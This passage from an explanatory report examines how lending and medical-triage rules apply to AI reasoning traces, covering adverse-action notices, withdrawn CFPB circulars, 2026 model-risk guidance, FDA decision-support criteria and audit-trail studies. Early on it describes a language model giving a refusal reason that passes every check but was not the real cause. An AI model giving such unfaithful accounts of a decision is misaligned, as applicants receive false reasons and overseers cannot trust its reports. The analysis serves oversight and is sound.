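The notice is much shorter than the account the European duty to explain requires. Most rule-based checks are also less relevant to it, because they test the steps of the reasoning, which the notice leaves out. The lender needs a short list of factors that is true of the particular decision, which requires faithfulness rather than validity.

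### A passed trace with the wrong reason

Suppose a lender scores each application with a conventional model and refuses anyone below 620. A language model then reads the file and writes the reasons for each refusal. One applicant scores 605, and her debt-to-income ratio is 42%. The lender's policy permits refusal above 40%, so the language model writes that her debts are too high for her income.

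The trace passes all six kinds of check. The ratio is correct, the figures match the file, the policy permits the refusal, and the reason agrees with the decision. But the applicant failed at the scoring stage, and the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the system that she failed. The language model explained a decision that other software had made, and no hidden bias was involved.

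The commentary offers two methods for finding the real reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 60 | 110 | −50 |
| Recent credit applications | 70 | 100 | −30 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 125 | 130 | −5 |
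| Payment record | 350 | 285 | +65 |
| Total | 605 | 625 | −20 |

The notice should name her short credit history and her recent credit applications. The ratio hardly mattered, so paying off some debt would probably not get her approved.

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there are no points to compare. The lender could change one factor at a time to a level typical of applicants who are barely approved, rerun the file, and see which change reduces refusals most. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't discuss language models, so the lender would have to argue that its method qualifies.

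If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons given must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. An officer who refused an application because of the 42% ratio can truthfully give that reason, even if something else produced the model's recommendation. The same explanation would be hard to believe from an officer who confirms every recommendation within seconds. If a score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

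### The withdrawn AI circulars

The CFPB once had two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 concerned complex algorithms in general. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concluded that lenders using AI can't rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", although the bureau won't rely on the guidance in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

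Withdrawing the circulars didn't remove the duty, because they only interpreted it. The commentary still requires lenders to describe the factors they actually considered, and the instructions for the sample forms remain. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel rule, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, a lender doesn't satisfy the duty by ticking a listed reason that it didn't use.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another. A lender that finds such a pattern in its paired tests may face less legal risk under this Act. But if a sentence about an applicant's religion turns an approval into a refusal, the lender has treated her differently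 because of her religion, which the Act still prohibits.

### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

US bank regulators also advise banks on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their main document on this, SR 11-7 from 2011. The new text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2), and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

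The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software, as long as no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the software's design or use.

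Both a language model that recommends refusing a loan and the program that checks its sums can therefore fall outside the guidance. The other components vary:

| Component | Within the guidance? |
|---|---|
| Conventional credit-scoring model | Yes |
| Language model that writes the recommendation | No, as generative AI |
| Program that recalculates the debt ratio | No, as deterministic rule-based software |
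| Program that applies a risk limit the bank derived from default data | Unclear, because a statistical theory may underpin the limit |
| Typicality audit, which learns common sequences of steps | Probably, because it is a statistical method |
| Process reward model | Arguably, because it produces a score rather than text |

The last row is the most debatable, since developers usually build process reward models from generative ones. If the regulators did count process reward models as models, a bank would have more guidance for them than for the language models whose reasoning they score.

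Falling outside the guidance has limited consequences because the guidance isn't binding. It is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC say that not following it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) more cautiously says that non-compliance "alone" won't. This is a change in tone, since examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

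Banks' use of AI is still supervised despite the exclusion. Under one footnote, banks should use their wider risk management and governance practices to choose controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. Under another, regulators can still act on legal violations and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that generative AI remains subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks.

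A bank can also apply the guidance's principles voluntarily. The guidance recommends validating a model before first use, comparing its output with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge it. For a rule-based check, the bank could plant errors in old loan files and measure the share that the check catches. It could repeat the test whenever its supplier updates the language model, because a program that always gives the same verdict on the same text can still catch fewer errors when the text changes.

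### What examiners have done since

By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Lawyers expected mortgage brokers to face similar questions, according to *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

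State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI. Their umbrella group published these in September, as Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The most relevant development for written reasoning is the OCC's (2026) framework for bank examiners. It covers banks' use of AI (which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence"), including in credit decisions. It includes extensions to model-risk management, human control, testing, and documentation and auditability. An OCC examiner may therefore ask for records of the systems that the April guidance left out.

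People disagree about whether this is enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that put agentic AI outside their guidance. Whatever Congress does, a refused applicant has a right to accurate reasons whether or not her lender's software counts as a model.

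### Whether a clinician can review the basis

For triage software in the US, much depends on whether it is legally a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

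1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It aims to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying primarily on it.

A tool that reads a patient's complaint and one set of vital signs might well meet the first two criteria, because the FDA doesn't generally treat single readings as a pattern. But the FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive task doesn't meet the fourth, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, one program it classes as a device uses a radiologist's findings and admission data to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

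A hospital can't exempt an urgent triage tool from device regulation by adding a reasoning trace, even a valid and faithful one. A long trace could make matters worse because it takes more time to read. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't settle which decisions are "time-critical". A patient with a sore throat can usually wait, but triage must first identify who can wait, so the task seems urgent for every patient.

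The checker may also be a device. Among the FDA's examples is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The danger-sign rule described earlier looks similar, since it alerts a nurse when a trace records a danger sign but no recommendation for emergency care. Bank regulators' guidance excludes many programs because they are simple, but the FDA's criteria depend on what the software is for, so a fixed rule gets no such exemption.

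The FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, which it says increases when people must act quickly, and it cites one source for this, a 2004 conference paper. The newer experiments with wrong AI advice support the general concern, but they don't establish how much the bias increases under time pressure.

Patient-facing tools fail the third criterion because they advise patients or caregivers instead of professionals. The FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device, but it doesn't enforce every device requirement against every health app. It refers developers to other policies, some of which cover software it has chosen not to pursue. A trace that passes the checks doesn't make a patient-facing tool exempt, because the exemption requires a professional user.

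### When a trace could count as the basis

A trace could help more with decisions that aren't urgent. One FDA example is software that recommends either conservative care or a surgical referral for chronic low back pain. A trace could list the patient's symptoms and their duration, match them to a guideline, and show which criterion led to the referral. The doctor could then check each fact against the notes. The FDA recommends providing this kind of information because it helps clinicians understand a recommendation when they can see how the logic applied to the patient.

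But the trace would be only part of the basis. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The doctor needs to know whether those data represent patients like hers, which a trace about one patient doesn't show. She also needs to know about missing or unexpected inputs, which a trace might not mention.

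In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the program still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, describe its training and validation data in enough detail, or identify the key variables that influenced the recommendation. A trace could name some of those variables, but if it left out one that mattered, the doctor would unknowingly review an incomplete basis for the recommendation.

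### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate their risk, and manage each one from design through review, use, monitoring and retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models.

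Friesen (2026) reported in July, in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A bank might offer its stored traces as that proof. But the guideline is about managing a model over its lifetime, so the bank would also need to show things that traces don't establish, however many pass: who approved the model, what the test results were, and what happens when performance declines.

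A bank such as TD operates in both Canada and the US, so the same language model could be subject to the Canadian guideline but excluded from the American guidance. Such a bank may find it simplest to keep one set of records that meets the stricter Canadian expectations.

### Audit trails and replayable records

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a fuller record than a trace and its verdict. It would be a chronological, tamper-evident record of a model's whole lifecycle, covering training data, model versions, tests and settings, and the names of the people who approved each change or waived a requirement.

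They describe a fictional bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version the customer used, which prompt template and settings were active, and who approved the release. At many organisations, this information is spread across email threads, configuration files and other systems. Keeping it in a single record would fit the model-risk guidance and E-23 well, since both cover how an institution manages its models.

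The audit trail wouldn't supply the reasons for a refusal notice, but it would identify the exact version and settings to use when testing those reasons. In a hospital, it could also show how often clinicians accept the software's suggestions with hardly any edits. The FDA's fourth criterion concerns the software's intended use, but the hospital should also want to know whether its doctors review the suggestions in practice.

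Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, studies a different kind of record, which lets an engineer rerun a case and compare the results. The study used 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented compliance alerts and data problems. On the data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates the problem to a person.

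Another model did the reverse in three compliance cases, calling the same tools in the same order every time but reaching different decisions. More runs are more likely to reveal such differences. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. So a lender that reruns a refusal three times and gets three refusals has learned fairly little about how stable the decision is.

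The study's own logs show that automatic records can mislead. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's output, it recorded a default, which was "quarantine" for the data problems. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the software. The logs also list a temperature of zero, which reduces randomness, for the Claude models, but the software never sent that setting to the provider.

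For a lender, the record of the original run matters more than the ability to repeat it. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose when it based a decision even partly on information from outside the application and its own files. Suppose an agent consults an outside credit report in one run but decides from the application alone in the next. A complete log of the original tool calls and their results can establish whether the agent obtained the report the first time, which a rerun can't do.

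Even that log wouldn't establish the principal reasons for a refusal. Khatchadourian proposes measuring whether the retained evidence supports each claim in an agent's output, but doesn't do so in the study. Such a measure would confirm that the applicant with the 605 score had a debt ratio of 42%, but not that the lender had refused her because of her short credit history.
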